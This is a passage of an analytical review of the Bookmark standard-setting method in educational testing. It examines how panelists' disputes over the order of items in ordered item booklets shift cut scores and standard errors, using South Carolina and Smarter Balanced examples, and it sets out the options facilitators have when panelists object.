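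Skaggs recalculated the item locations under two more elaborate models, the three-parameter model and the bifactor model. The bifactor model treats each answer as depending on a general ability and a second factor specific to the passage, so it accounts for dependence between questions on the same passage. If the Rasch model's simplifications had caused the disputes, the items that panelists argued about should have moved under these models.

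Three models, including the Rasch model, put the items in very similar orders once Skaggs left out those with high difficulty and low discrimination. These exceptions are expected because the Rasch model ignores differences in discrimination. The items whose positions differed most between models were not the items that panelists disagreed about most, and changing the model did not resolve the disagreement.

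This is good evidence that neither the statistical model nor the dependence among items on the same passage is to blame, at least for this test. Passages could still matter in other ways, since a panelist who finds a passage hard may think that every question on it is hard, including the easy ones. Skaggs compared models, not samples of examinees, so the results do not address sampling error. The items in question were those on which the panelists disagreed with one another, so the comparison could have missed any that all of them thought were misplaced.

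Research on response probabilities (RPs) supports the same conclusion. Beretvas found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between item orders at different RPs. By the arccosine formula, these correspond to reversing about 5% to 12% of the pairs, compared with 31% for experts like Goodwin's. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different tests, but the gap is wide. Pairs that switch when the RP changes also tend to have similar locations, so a panelist who objects that an easy item appears far too late in the booklet is probably not objecting to the choice of RP. On a large, well-calibrated test, most item disordinality must come from the panelists' judgments or from features of the items, and only a little from the statistics used to order the booklet.

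### Whether the experts see something the statistics miss

Whether the experts are wrong depends partly on what they mean by "harder". If a panelist means that fewer examinees would answer the item correctly, the test results show whether the panelist is right, apart from the uncertainties above. Even a few examinees' answers can be a better guide to this than an expert's opinion. If the panelist means that the item requires more of the skill being tested, success rates are only indirect evidence, because wording, tempting answers and gaps in teaching also affect them.

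The transport experts show how hard it is to tell which meaning applies. For the March paper, their rankings and Angoff estimates correlated at 0.84, although the two tasks were quite different. The rankings and estimates correlated with the candidates' results at only 0.18 and 0.30 respectively. Such consistent judgments must reflect a real, shared perception. It might concern how advanced the content is, or it might equally be a misconception that the experts had picked up from the same syllabus and textbooks. Curcin and colleagues concluded that the rankings represented the experts' genuine views, but suspected that some of those views were deficient.

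Bejar's experts predicted item difficulty better overall than the average difficulty for each type of error did, so they had some insight of their own. But by their own account, they failed to find principles that explained why one item was harder than another. This is a reason not to take a panelist's explanation at face value, even when the panelist's prediction is right.

On this evidence, a lone objection is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. A reversal that several panelists made independently in blind rankings deserves more attention, but the case of the transport experts suggests that agreement alone is not enough. A better test is to act on the panelists' explanation. If they say an item is easy but badly worded, the organizer can reword it and give the new version to a similar group of examinees. If the item then moves forward to about where the panelists would have put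 it, the original wording made it harder. If it stays put, it was hard for some other reason. In 1981, Bejar put the cost of preparing and processing a trial of 50 items at about $4,000. A panel that meets for a few days will rarely have time for a trial, so facilitators usually have to respond to objections without knowing which explanation is correct.

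## What a disputed order does to the cut score

A panelist who objects to the item order, for whatever reason, still has to put the bookmark on one page. South Carolina's third-grade reading session shows how much that choice can affect the cut score, because Data Recognition Corporation published the location of all 49 items in the booklet. The company used the Rasch model at RP 0.50, so each location is the item's difficulty.

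### One disputed item

Suppose a panelist goes through this booklet and asks at each page whether the borderline pupil has at least an even chance of success. This hypothetical example uses real locations.

| Pages | Locations (logits) | Panelist's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | −1.94 to −1.55 | yes |
| 7 | −1.39 | no |
| 8 to 16 | −1.33 to −1.13 | yes |
| 17 to 49 | −0.82 to 3.32 | no |

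One panelist thinks the item on page 7 is harder than the nine that follow it, but otherwise agrees with the booklet's difficulty order. If she stops at the first "no", her bookmark goes on page 6 and her cut score is −1.5534 logits. If she looks for the last "yes", it goes on page 16 and her cut score is −1.1335. The difference of 0.42 logits is about 14 times the standard error of 0.0298 that the company reported for the panel's cut score. The Rasch model predicts that a pupil at the lower cut score would answer about 12.7 of the 49 items correctly, and one at the higher cut score about 16.3.

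Facilitators in South Carolina asked for the last item that 50 out of 100 such pupils would answer correctly. Taken literally, that wording favors the last-yes rule. Under the usual Bookmark instructions, as Lin describes them, borderline examinees should have at least the chosen probability of success on every item before the bookmark and a lower probability on every item after it. For this panelist, the first condition rules out page 16 and the second rules out page 6.

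How much a disputed item distorts the cut score depends on where the item sits. The next table shows the same panelist, whose answers otherwise change between pages 16 and 17, with her single "no" on different pages.

| Page with the stray "no" | First-no cut score | Distance below page 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1.78 | 0.65 |
| 7 | −1.55 | 0.42 |
| 11 | −1.25 | 0.11 |
| 15 | −1.16 | 0.03 |

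A stray "yes" beyond page 17 has the same effect on the last-yes rule. If she thought the borderline pupil would manage the item on page 30 but none of the items around it, that rule would put her cut score at 0.03, more than a logit above page 16.

Lin writes that disordinality is especially a problem near the cut points, while in this table a dispute does more harm the farther it lies from page 16. Both can be true because a panelist is unlikely to misjudge an item that is much too easy for the borderline pupil. If she does, she may well disregard a lone "no" on page 3 when thirteen "yes" answers follow it. Close to the cut, a small misjudgment is enough to change an answer, and this can happen on many items.

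### Small errors on every page

Real panelists will misjudge many items slightly instead of one item badly. To see what that does, suppose that every panelist has exactly the same standard in mind, a borderline pupil of ability −1.0, and perceives each item's difficulty with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The chance that a panelist says "yes" to an item of difficulty b is then

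p = Φ((−1.0 − b) / 0.3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A panelist who follows the first-no rule reaches page k only by saying "yes" to every page up to it, so the chance of a bookmark on page k or later is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

These panelists are very good judges of difficulty. Their perceived difficulties would correlate at about 0.96 with the true ones, compared with 0.55 for Goodwin's experts. They say "no" to page 3 only about 1% of the time, to page 7 about 10%, and to page 15 about 32%. But a panelist who stops at the first "no" has to say "yes" to every earlier page to reach page 16, and only 7% would get that far.

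| Panelists | Median page | Cut score (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 16 | −1.13 |
| Errors, first-no rule | 9 | −1.27 |
| Errors, last-yes rule | 18 | −0.74 |

The same panel applying the same standard produces cut scores half a logit apart, depending on how its members handle items that seem out of place. Doubling the errors to 0.6 logits moves the median first-no bookmark back to page 5.

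Individual bookmarks also scatter. Under the first-no rule, about 96% of them fall between page 3 and page 16, although nobody disagrees about the standard. The real panelists' first-round bookmarks ran from page 2 to page 16. Panelists who judged items perfectly but held different standards could produce the same spread, so bookmarks alone cannot show whether South Carolina's panelists disagreed about the standard or shared one and misjudged the items.

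In this example, the first-no rule lowers the cut score on average, and the same effect may have occurred in a 2005 pilot for the mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Panelists using Mapmark, the Bookmark variant that Schulz and Mitzel describe, generally set lower cut scores over four rounds than panelists using a form of the Angoff method. Schulz (2006) suggested that the Mapmark panelists might have placed their bookmarks too early because some items seemed out of order to them.

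Reckase offered another explanation for low cut scores, one that doesn't involve disputes over item order. The cut score is the location of the last item before the bookmark, so it can never be above the ability that the panelist had in mind and is usually somewhat below it. The table's error-free panelists, for example, intend a cut score of −1.0 but get −1.13, because no item lies between −1.13 and −0.82. Yousefi Afrashteh (2021), in *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods*, notes that Reckase found the same downward bias in simulations without errors of judgment. A low Bookmark cut score is therefore weak evidence that panelists disputed the order. To attribute the low score to a disputed order, a researcher would have to show that it fell by more than the gaps between items can explain.

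### What the standard error covers

The standard error is supposed to tell policymakers how much the cut score might change with a different panel. Data Recognition Corporation calculated it with a formula from the method's developers:

SE = √( (S² / N) × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ).

S is the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores, N is the number of panelists, n is the number at each table, and r is the correlation between panelists at the same table. If cut scores were no more alike within tables than between them, r would be 0 and the formula would reduce to the usual S/√N. But panelists at the same table discuss the same items and hear the same arguments, so their bookmarks tend to be similar, and each additional person at the table adds less information.

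South Carolina had 25 panelists at five tables. The table below shows the formula's results for a standard deviation of 0.15 logits and five panelists per table.

| r | Equivalent number of independent panelists | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.067 |

The company reported the standard error, 0.0298, but neither S nor r. That standard error means that S was at most 0.149, unless panelists at the same table were less alike than panelists at different tables.

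A dispute about one item can easily produce more spread than that. If 20 panelists all judged the South Carolina booklet as the invented panelist does, with a single "no" on page 7, but half stopped there and half carried on to page 16, their cut scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 logits, although they agreed about every item. If the two readings were spread evenly over four tables, the standard error would be about 0.05. If discussion led two tables to stop and the other two to carry on, r would be 1 and the standard error about 0.11. An organizer who left out the correlation would report 0.05 in both cases.

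Fitzpatrick (2017), in *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies*, found that the usual calculations also tend to understate the error in a cut score. When Fitzpatrick modeled the differences within and between groups of panelists, the error estimates tended to be larger than those from traditional methods. In simulations, where the true cut score was known, the wider confidence intervals were also more likely to contain it.

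A split panel also makes the median unstable, and Bookmark organizers use the median to combine the bookmarks. If 13 of 25 panelists choose page 6 and 12 choose page 16, the median is page 6. If one of the 13 switches to page 16, the median moves there too and the cut score rises by 0.42 logits. Data Recognition Corporation multiplied its standard errors by 1.253 because it used a median, but that factor, the square root of π/2, is right for large samples from a normal distribution. If panelists in general were evenly divided between the two pages, the medians of repeated panels of 25 would have a standard deviation of 0.21 logits, about four times the standard error calculated with that factor.

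The company also published a larger figure, a total error of 0.1142, which adds the test's own measurement error:

total error = 1.253 × √(CSEM² / N + SE²).

The conditional standard error of measurement (CSEM) is the uncertainty in a single pupil's ability estimate near the cut score, here 0.4307 logits. The reported total can be reproduced only if N is 25, the number of panelists. It is unclear why a larger panel would make the test measure any pupil more precisely. Even measured against this total, the single dispute on page 7 shifts the cut score by almost four standard errors.

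Neither figure includes the change between rounds. The company calculated the standard error from the second-round bookmarks, when the median was page 10 and the cut score would have been −1.2471. It had a good reason to use that round because, as Lin explains, the tables work independently until then, so the differences between them show how much another set of tables might differ. But the panel finally recommended −1.5534, about ten standard errors lower.

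### Agreement about items or about a number

Bookmarks usually move closer together from round to round, but this does not necessarily mean that the panelists have settled their disagreements. Lin describes a typical pattern in which the spread is largest in the first round, drops sharply in the second and stays about the same in the third, and interprets it as panelists arriving at a stable view of where the bookmark belongs. The South Carolina bookmarks also moved closer together, but their position shifted.

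| Round | Lowest to highest page | Distance in logits | Median page | Location of the median page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 to 16 | 0.65 | 12 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 5 to 14 | 0.43 | 10 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 5 to 11 | 0.35 | 6 | −1.55 |

The median pages are medians of the five tables' medians. The median of all 25 individual bookmarks was page 11 in the first round, so at least half of the panelists began at page 11 or beyond. By the last round, nobody was beyond page 11. Between the second round and the third, the highest bookmark came down from page 14 to page 11 while the lowest stayed at page 5, so the range narrowed only because panelists with high cut scores lowered them.

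The median barely moved after the panelists had an hour for the first round's results and table discussion. Almost the whole drop came the next morning, after 45 minutes on the second round's results, which included each table leader's reasons and the percentage of pupils in the lowest level. If the panelists had been resolving disputes about items, most of the movement should have come after the table discussion. Schools would have to hold back the pupils in the lowest level, so a panelist who was uneasy about the percentage had a reason to move the bookmark that was unrelated to page 7 or any other item.

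The spacing of items in the booklet may also have helped the panelists settle on page 6. The difficulty gap between pages 6 and 7 is 0.16 logits, the largest between neighboring pages in the first 16. In the exit survey, all 25 panelists rated an "item separation chart" very useful. If the chart showed the distances between neighboring items, it would have made this gap look like a natural place to stop, whatever the panelists thought of the items on either side.

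This reading is uncertain, because the table leaders' reasons may have changed some panelists' minds about the items. The company's figures can't show whether this happened, since a panelist persuaded that page 7 is hard and one who wants fewer pupils held back both end up at page 6. Only private marks made before and after each discussion would distinguish the two cases.

Panelists can also converge when they have no item order to accept or dispute. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a panel for the written Korean medical licensing examination used a version of the Angoff method in which panelists judge only whether a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Over five rounds, the standard error of the panel's opinion fell steadily, and the cut score fell from 217 to 198 points out of 320 before it settled.

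Lin quotes Cizek (2001), who wrote that group discussion and impact data mainly pull a panel's result "toward what is", meaning the current distribution of examinees' performance. On that view, a small final spread shows that the panelists saw the same information and reacted to it the same way.

### Whether disputes widen the spread

Lin says the variability of panelists' cut scores "may increase" because of item disordinality. The examples above show how that could happen, but their panelists are invented. Published comparisons of Bookmark with Angoff panels might seem to count against the idea, because Bookmark panelists usually agree more closely on the cut score.

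Buckendahl, Smith, Impara and Plake (2002) used modified forms of both methods, and their Bookmark teachers varied less than their Angoff teachers. They ordered the Bookmark items by the proportion of pupils who answered each correctly in a pilot test, and set no response probability. Each of the 11 Bookmark teachers thought of a barely proficient pupil they had taught and looked for the point where this pupil would probably get everything before it right and everything after it wrong. Each of the 12 Angoff teachers also thought of such a pupil and judged whether the pupil would answer each item correctly. Both groups saw performance data before a second and final round.

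The variance of the final cut scores was 120 for the Angoff teachers and 75 for the Bookmark teachers. This ratio of 1.6 is not statistically significant, because with groups of this size it would have to reach about 3.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

Later studies in medical education found larger differences. *Applying the Bookmark method to medical education* (2013) compared cut scores for a practical test of aseptic technique. The Angoff cut score had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, while the Bookmark cut scores for two performance levels had standard deviations of 10.7 and 9.2. Yousefi Afrashteh randomly divided 24 laboratory science specialists between the two methods, though one Bookmark panelist later dropped out, and had them set a pass mark for a 32-item test that 190 laboratory workers had taken. Agreement among panelists, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85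 for the Bookmark panel and 0.61 for the Angoff panel. Kappa is 1 when all panelists' cut scores pass and fail the same people and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

These results suggest that the Bookmark method gives a smaller spread than the Angoff method. They provide little evidence about the effect of disordinality, because none of the comparisons was between a Bookmark panel that disputed the item order and one that accepted it. The Bookmark method's advantage could still shrink when panelists dispute the order.

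The figures from Buckendahl and colleagues' 2002 study also show that disagreement about particular items has little effect on an Angoff cut score, because many mistakes cancel out when 69 yes-or-no answers are added up. If a teacher's errors on different items are independent, they add at most 69 × 0.25, or about 17, to the variance of the total score. The observed variance was 120, so at least 86% of it must have come from differences that ran through the whole test, such as one teacher picturing a weaker pupil than another did.

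In a 2005 study that Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow summarize, Ferdous and Plake found that they could reliably recover an Angoff panel's cut score from random subsets of the items. A Bookmark cut score lacks this redundancy because it depends on the one page where the panelist stops.

Changing the booklet and measuring the cut score gives more direct evidence. In *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) varied the difficulty of the ordered item booklets given to content experts. A panelist with a fixed standard should bookmark a later page in an easy booklet than in a hard one and set about the same cut score with both. Instead, the experts' cut scores varied substantially and systematically with booklet difficulty.

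*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* (Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) reports a companion experiment that randomly assigned experts to an RP of 0.67 or 0.80. The two groups set substantially different cut scores. The South Carolina map shows how consistent experts would have to move the bookmark. For a borderline pupil of ability 0.1, it belongs on page 20 at RP 0.67 and on page 8 at RP 0.80, which gives almost equal cut scores of 0.01 and 0.06. An expert who leaves the bookmark on page 20 at RP 0.80 raises the cut score by 0.68 logits.

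One explanation for both results is that experts choose a page partly by how far into the booklet it is. If so, they pay less attention to individual items than the first-no and last-yes rules imply, and a single item that seems out of place often would not stop them. Lin's concern about variability would then be less serious, but the standard would depend partly on the booklet.

Disordinality could also produce part of the effect that Clauser and colleagues found. An easy booklet contains more items below the standard, and each one gives panelists another chance to say "no" by mistake. In the earlier example, where panelists misjudge every item slightly and stop at the first "no", the median bookmark is on page 9. If the organizer removed the items on pages 7 to 13, the median would fall on what was page 14, and the cut score would rise by 0.10 logits. Panelists who place the bookmark by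 its position in the booklet would also set a higher cut score with the harder booklet, so the direction of the effect cannot show which explanation is right.

Shuffling the booklet would separate the two explanations more clearly. *Evaluating the bookmark standard setting method* (Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and Gerrow, 2011) addresses random item ordering. If the 49 South Carolina items were in random order, a panelist who judged that the borderline pupil had mastered 16 of them would, on average, give the first "no" on page 1 or 2 and the last "yes" around page 47. A panelist who was judging the items would find no sensible place for a bookmark and should object, while one going by position could place it without much trouble.

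Disordinality can also leave the spread of bookmarks unchanged. If all 25 South Carolina panelists thought the item on page 7 too hard and stopped there, the standard deviation and the standard error would both be zero, but the cut score would still be 0.42 logits lower than if they had all gone on to page 16. Curcin and colleagues' study of road transport experts suggests that such a shared misjudgment is a realistic possibility. Lin's prediction fits panels whose members object to different items or handle the same objection differently. Organizers could test it by collecting blind rankings before the first round and comparing the spread of bookmarks between panels that disagree a lot about the order and panels that disagree little.

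## What facilitators do when panelists object to the order

Facilitators have few good options once a panelist insists that an item is in the wrong place, because the booklet is finished, the rest of the panel is waiting, and nobody in the room knows for certain why examinees found the item hard or easy. Organizers can make such objections rarer and less damaging through how they build and explain the booklet. *Standard Setting Design and Implementation* describes these choices for a workshop run by Smarter Balanced, a consortium of US states that share English and mathematics tests. In October 2014, 482 panelists met in Dallas and used the Bookmark method to set three cut scores on each of 14 tests.

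### Building the booklet

The consortium's contractors, Measurement Incorporated and CTB/McGraw-Hill, expected to have 100 to 200 usable items for each test and needed about 70. They looked for items with acceptable statistics and left out any that showed differential item functioning. That last check can prevent some curriculum disputes, but only if it compares schools that teach a topic with schools that don't, and not just boys with girls. Skaggs's work suggests also screening out difficult items with low discrimination, because those items changed places in the order when the statistical model changed.

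Measurement Incorporated recommended a response probability of 0.67 and worried that at 0.50 an item's discrimination would no longer affect its place in the order. The consortium's technical advisers chose 0.50 anyway. This choice also helps facilitators, because poorly discriminating items no longer move towards the back of the booklet, where they would puzzle panelists.

The contractors also divided the scale into three parts, each covering a third of the pupils, and aimed for about the same number of items in each. Within each part, they chose items at different locations so that moving a bookmark by one page would always change the cut score, but only a little. They suggested that the consortium reject booklets with many gaps or with neighboring items at the same location, and offered about ten spare items per booklet as replacements. Reviewers removed and added several items for each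 test before the workshop.

South Carolina's reading booklet shows the problem this planning is meant to avoid. The nine items on pages 8 to 16 lie within 0.2 logits of one another, and the next item is 0.31 logits harder. Panelists could argue at length about the order of those nine items with little effect on the cut score, while moving the bookmark one page across the gap could change it a great deal.

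Even perfect spacing would not stop panelists from disputing neighboring items. Take the panelists from the earlier example, who misperceive each item's difficulty by a typical 0.3 logits. They would reverse two items that are d logits apart with probability

Φ(−d / (0.3 × √2)).

For neighboring items 0.08 logits apart, as in a booklet of 50 items spread over four logits, this comes to 43%. To reduce it to 5%, the organizer would have to place items 0.7 logits apart, leaving only six or seven pages in a booklet covering four logits. Filling gaps therefore makes disputes over neighboring items more common but less consequential, since each one involves a smaller distance on the scale.

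Panelists need the items' locations as well as their page numbers to see how small these distances are. In Dallas, an on-screen item map listed every item's location in scale points, along with the content standard it measured. Schulz and Mitzel's panelists, who worked on the national twelfth-grade mathematics test in 2004, had a chart with the items spread along a vertical scale, because differences in difficulty are easy to ignore in a table. But a conspicuous gap on a chart may attract bookmarks just because it is visible, as may have happened in South Carolina.

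### Explaining where the order comes from

A facilitator who says only that the items run from easy to hard is likely to be asked who decided that. Saying that the order comes from pupils' results, and which pupils they were, is more accurate and easier to defend. For the Dallas booklets, they were pupils who took a field test in spring 2014. The argument then shifts from whose judgment is better to whether those pupils resemble the ones the panelist has in mind, which is a reasonable question. *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise* (Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, 2008) points out that difficulties from a field test may differ from later ones, because the results don't count for pupils, and teachers have not yet adjusted their lessons to the test. Facilitators should tell panelists this too.

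Location is harder to explain. The contractors for Smarter Balanced proposed an analogy with 100 chess players lined up from complete novice to expert. A newcomer finds their place in the line by looking for the player they would beat half the time. Someone who belongs at position 40 beats player 39 slightly more than half the time and player 41 slightly less. On a test scale with an RP of 0.50, items take the place of opponents. The analogy is useful for disputes over order because chess players are ranked by their results, and a player whose style looks difficult can still be easy to beat.

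Facilitators can also warn panelists that some items will look out of place. Schulz and Mitzel told panelists they might see no meaningful difference between adjacent items, and that a few items might not fit their expectations of difficulty. Ferrara and colleagues train panelists to expect some back-and-forth. Panelists warned beforehand are less likely to treat the first odd item as proof that the whole booklet is wrong.

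It is uncertain how much of such training panelists absorb. Baron and colleagues found in a survey that some teachers misread their data, and they call for more training in how to use such data and for organizers to evaluate whether panelists have understood it. These teachers worked on an alternate assessment, so panels for ordinary tests may do better or worse.

The readiness form in Dallas relied on panelists' own judgment of whether they were ready. The online version asked them to tick "yes" or "no" beside statements such as "I understand the procedure" and "I am ready to begin". A panelist who misunderstands the order without realizing it will tick "yes". A question with a right answer would catch more of these cases. The form could ask, "A pupil has an even chance on page 30. Is the same pupil's chance on page 20 higher, lower or impossible to tell?" Anyone who answers "impossible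 to tell" because the items cover different topics does not yet understand what the order means, and it is better to find this out before the first round than during the third.

### Asking what makes each item harder

The Dallas workshop closely followed Lewis and Green's advice to discuss every item thoroughly, and Lewis himself gave the orientation to the method. For every page, panelists considered what skills a pupil needs to know the correct answer, what makes the item harder than the preceding items, and whether a pupil at the threshold of the level would have at least an even chance of earning the point.

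Panelists spent the first afternoon on only the first two questions. They typed notes on the items with a comment tool and discussed them at their tables. The organizers had allowed about three hours, but every panel needed another 30 to 60 minutes the next morning. That is three to three and a half minutes per page for a 70-page booklet, including time to learn the software. Schulz and Mitzel set aside nine hours of a four-day meeting for the same kind of review, and their panelists worked through the items individually before discussing them at their tables.

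The comment tool was meant to support discussion between rounds, when panelists compared their bookmarks and comments at their tables. It could also have recorded disputes item by item, though the comments would not have been entirely independent because panelists were already talking with their tablemates as they typed.

The third question implicitly contains a rule for handling disputes, called the first-no rule. A panelist who answers "yes" moves on to the next item, and one who answers "no" places the bookmark there. *Review of Smarter Balanced Achievement Level Setting* (Willhoft, 2014), presented to California's board of education, illustrates the rule with a training slide showing a 22-page booklet. A pupil at the threshold has at least an even chance on every item from 1 to 17 and less than an even chance on every item from 18 to 22.

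Schulz and Mitzel started from the same simple picture, but they told panelists to read past the first item they judged too difficult and look for later ones that the borderline pupil should still have mastered. Their slide divided the booklet into pages of sure mastery, pages of sure non-mastery, and a "not sure" stretch between them where the bookmark could go. Their panelists could therefore disagree with the order and still finish the task. A panelist who followed the Dallas instructions literally would stop at page 7 of the South Carolina booklet and never reconsider page 16.

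Two facilitators worked in each of the 16 rooms in Dallas, and a 60-page script that the consortium had approved kept their instructions uniform. They attended a two-hour training session the evening before their panels began. Uniform instructions matter when panelists dispute the item order, because an improvised answer can shift a standard. If one facilitator tells a worried panelist to skip the item that seems out of order and another tells a panelist with the same worry to stop there, the two panelists can set very different cut scores.

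The results give only indirect evidence of how the panels handled disputes about the order. After the table discussions that followed the first round, the median bookmark for Level 3, the on-target level, moved by an average of 1.5 pages across the 14 tests. It moved by another 2.2 pages after panelists saw the percentage of pupils at each level, and two of the mathematics tests accounted for half of that movement. These small shifts could mean that panelists rarely disputed the order, or that the effects of their disputes canceled out.

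Another 2,660 people placed a bookmark online, using the same booklets without the training and discussion. The middle half of the 321 who reviewed eleventh-grade English placed it between about pages 12 and 58. As in South Carolina, the placements could have varied because people misjudged items or held different standards, but the online reviewers could also have hurried through a long booklet.

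Panelists in Dallas seemed satisfied. At least 97% were confident or very confident about each of their final bookmarks, and 92% agreed that the recommended cut scores were defensible and appropriate. But none of the 14 statements on the evaluation form was about item order. Panelists can also approve of a procedure and doubt its result. In a later Smarter Balanced review of cut scores for grades 9 and 10, the mathematics group generally endorsed the process, but only 12% of its members found the final cut scores, including the ones they had set themselves, reasonable. Their main complaint was that nobody had clearly defined what ninth- and tenth-graders should know.

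### Whether panelists would explain any order

The question "What makes this item more difficult than preceding items?" presupposes that the item is more difficult. A panelist who disagrees will find it easier to supply a reason than to reject the question, so critics can fairly say that it invites people to rationalize whatever order they are shown. Sometimes the difference in difficulty is tiny. For the items on pages 10 and 12 of the South Carolina booklet, a pupil with a 50% chance on one has roughly a 49.75% chance on the other, and any skill that a panelist names to explain the difference is probably invented.

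The reasons panelists invent for an item's difficulty can affect the cut score. Suppose pupils did badly on an item because of a tempting wrong answer, but a panelist decides it is hard because it takes two steps to solve. She may conclude that borderline pupils cannot solve two-step problems and place her bookmark at the next one. Clauser and colleagues found that experts set different cut scores with easier and harder booklets. This would happen if experts judged difficulty partly from the booklet. It would also happen if they placed bookmarks by position, so the finding is consistent with the objection but does not prove it.

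However, the question evidently does not persuade panelists to accept everything they see. Skaggs and Tessema's panelists still disagreed after discussing the items, and AQA's item writers and examiners struggled to accept the order in both trials. But all of these panels saw real orders, which were mostly right, so their resistance does not show that they would notice a false one.

Pupils' results have already ranked the items, but panelists still need to read each one closely enough to see what it demands. The better defense of asking them why an item ranks where it does is that looking for a reason makes them read this closely, even if the reason they find is incomplete. This defense is convincing for items that are well apart on the scale and hard because of the skill being tested. It fails for near-ties, where there is no reason to find, and for items whose difficulty comes from a flaw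 in the wording.

Facilitators can still ask why an item is harder than the ones before it, but only for some comparisons. Schulz and Mitzel had panelists look for skills that an item requires but easier items with similar content do not. Panelists then compare an algebra item with easier algebra items and don't have to explain why it is harder than a question about reading a graph. Facilitators could also skip pairs of items that are very close together on the item map and accept "I don't think it is harder" as a complete answer.

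An organizer could test the objection with a practice booklet that prints two items with clearly different locations in the correct order for half of the tables and in reverse for the other half. Every table explains why the later item is harder. If the tables with the reversed pair give reasons just as fluently and rarely protest, panelists' reasons about the real booklet are weak evidence of difficulty. The facilitator would have to reveal the trick before the first round. Davis-Becker and colleagues studied a more drastic version of the same idea, a booklet in wholly random order.

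### When a panelist still disagrees

After the discussion, the simplest response is to hold to the order. The statistical case for this is strong when a single panelist objects, because experts like Goodwin's would put about 31% of item pairs in the wrong order. But holding to the order does not settle where the bookmark goes. The panelist described earlier thinks the borderline pupil would fail page 7 of the South Carolina booklet and manage pages 8 to 16. According to the Rasch model, a pupil with an even chance on page 16 has a 56% chance on page 7, so her answers cannot all be right. She can make them consistent by changing page 7 to "yes", which gives the higher of her two possible cut scores, or by changing the nine later pages to "no", which gives the lower. A facilitator who says "trust the order" and leaves her to stop at page 7 has in effect chosen the lower standard for her. It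 would be better to point out the conflict and ask her which answers she wants to change.

#### Treating the item as an anomaly

A facilitator can also let the disagreement stand and tell the panelist not to give one item so much weight. Ferrara and colleagues built this into their Item-Descriptor Matching method. Panelists work through an ordered booklet and decide which performance level's description best fits the skills each item requires, rather than estimating a borderline pupil's chances of answering correctly. They write down every match, so a lone "Basic" item among several "Proficient" ones is easy to spot. Ferrara and colleagues regard such an item as most likely an anomaly.

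Where their matches alternate between two levels, panelists mark a threshold region. It starts at the first item matched to the higher level after a consistent run of the lower one, and ends just before the first run of three matches to the higher level. The rule resembles the stopping rules in individual IQ tests. The paper's example shows alternating matches around the boundary between Below Basic and Basic.

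| Page | Location (scale points) | Matched level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 490 | Below Basic |
| 9 | 492 | Basic |
| 10 | 496 | Below Basic |
| 11 | 497 | Basic |
| 12 | 497 | Basic |
| 13 | 499 | Below Basic |
| 14 | 499 | Below Basic |
| 15 | 500 | Basic |

All the earlier pages match Below Basic, and pages 16 to 19 match Basic. Pages 11 and 12 are only a run of two, so the first run of three starts on page 15 and the threshold region covers pages 9 to 14, at locations 492 to 499. In the preferred approach, panelists reread the items in the region and choose the cut score within it. A statistician may instead take the midpoint, here 495.5, or fit a logistic regression, a curve for how the chance of a "Basic" match rises with location. Fitted to pages 1 to 19, the curve reaches 50% at about 495.3, close to the midpoint.

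The paper also mentions fitting the curve to the threshold region alone, which would go wrong here because the curve would slope downward. The three items in the region that the panelist matched to Basic have an average location of 495.3, below the average of 498.0 for the three matched to Below Basic.

The midpoint of the threshold region is less sensitive to a single judgment than a first-no rule. If a match to Below Basic counts as a "yes", a panelist who stops at the first "no" gets a cut score of 490, the location of page 8. If she changed her mind about page 9 alone, her cut score would rise 6 points to 496. The same change would shift the start of the threshold region to page 11 and raise the midpoint 2.5 points to 498.

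The number three is a convention. If a panelist were matching at random between two levels, six items would contain a run of three higher matches 31% of the time, ending the region too early. Requiring a run of four would lower that chance to 12.5% but make some regions longer than necessary.

The rule also conflicts with the advice to ignore anomalies. Applied literally to the South Carolina panelist, the rule starts the region at her stray "no" on page 7 and ends it on page 16, before the unbroken run of "no" answers. Her cut score then depends on which response is chosen.

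| Facilitator's instruction | Cut score (logits) |
| --- | --- |
| Stop at the first "no" | −1.55 |
| Take the midpoint of pages 7 to 16 | −1.26 |
| Ignore page 7 as an anomaly | −1.13 |
| Remove page 7 from the booklet | −1.13 |

Her opinion of the items is the same in every row. Organizers therefore need to choose the instruction before the meeting and give it to every table, because a facilitator who chooses it after seeing the bookmarks is also choosing the standard.

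#### Removing the item

Removing a disputed page from the booklet is technically easy, because the item stays on the real test and the other items' locations do not change. However, when panelists stop at the first "no", removing an item they think is too hard lets them read on and raises the cut score, while removing an item further back that seems too easy changes nothing. A panel allowed to remove disputed items would therefore tend to raise the standard without discussing it. If only some tables removed an item, they would also be judging different booklets.

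Smarter Balanced avoided this by replacing items before the workshop, when nobody had placed a bookmark. During a meeting, a facilitator can most easily justify removing an item by pointing to a defect unrelated to the panel's opinion of its difficulty, such as a misprint or a second correct answer.

#### Changing the judgment

The remaining option is to ask panelists for a judgment that depends less on the order. Item-Descriptor Matching does this throughout, since a panelist can match page 13 to a lower level than page 12 without breaking any instruction. Ferrara and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that teachers are better at this task than at estimating probabilities, but they acknowledge that there is little empirical research on the method and none on how panelists think while using it.

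The panelists that Schulz and Mitzel describe placed bookmarks in the first round, then switched to judging groups of items with similar content, such as elementary probability or the properties of triangles. For each group, they saw the percentage that a pupil at the current cut score would be expected to answer correctly, and judged whether it was too low, too high or about right. They then chose a point on the scale instead of a page to bookmark. One misplaced item has little influence on a group's average, and facilitators reminded panelists not to attach too much importance to where the cut score lay relative to any single item. The method takes time and works best in a subject that divides into groups of clearly different difficulty. Mathematics does, but Schulz and Mitzel expect that reading may not.

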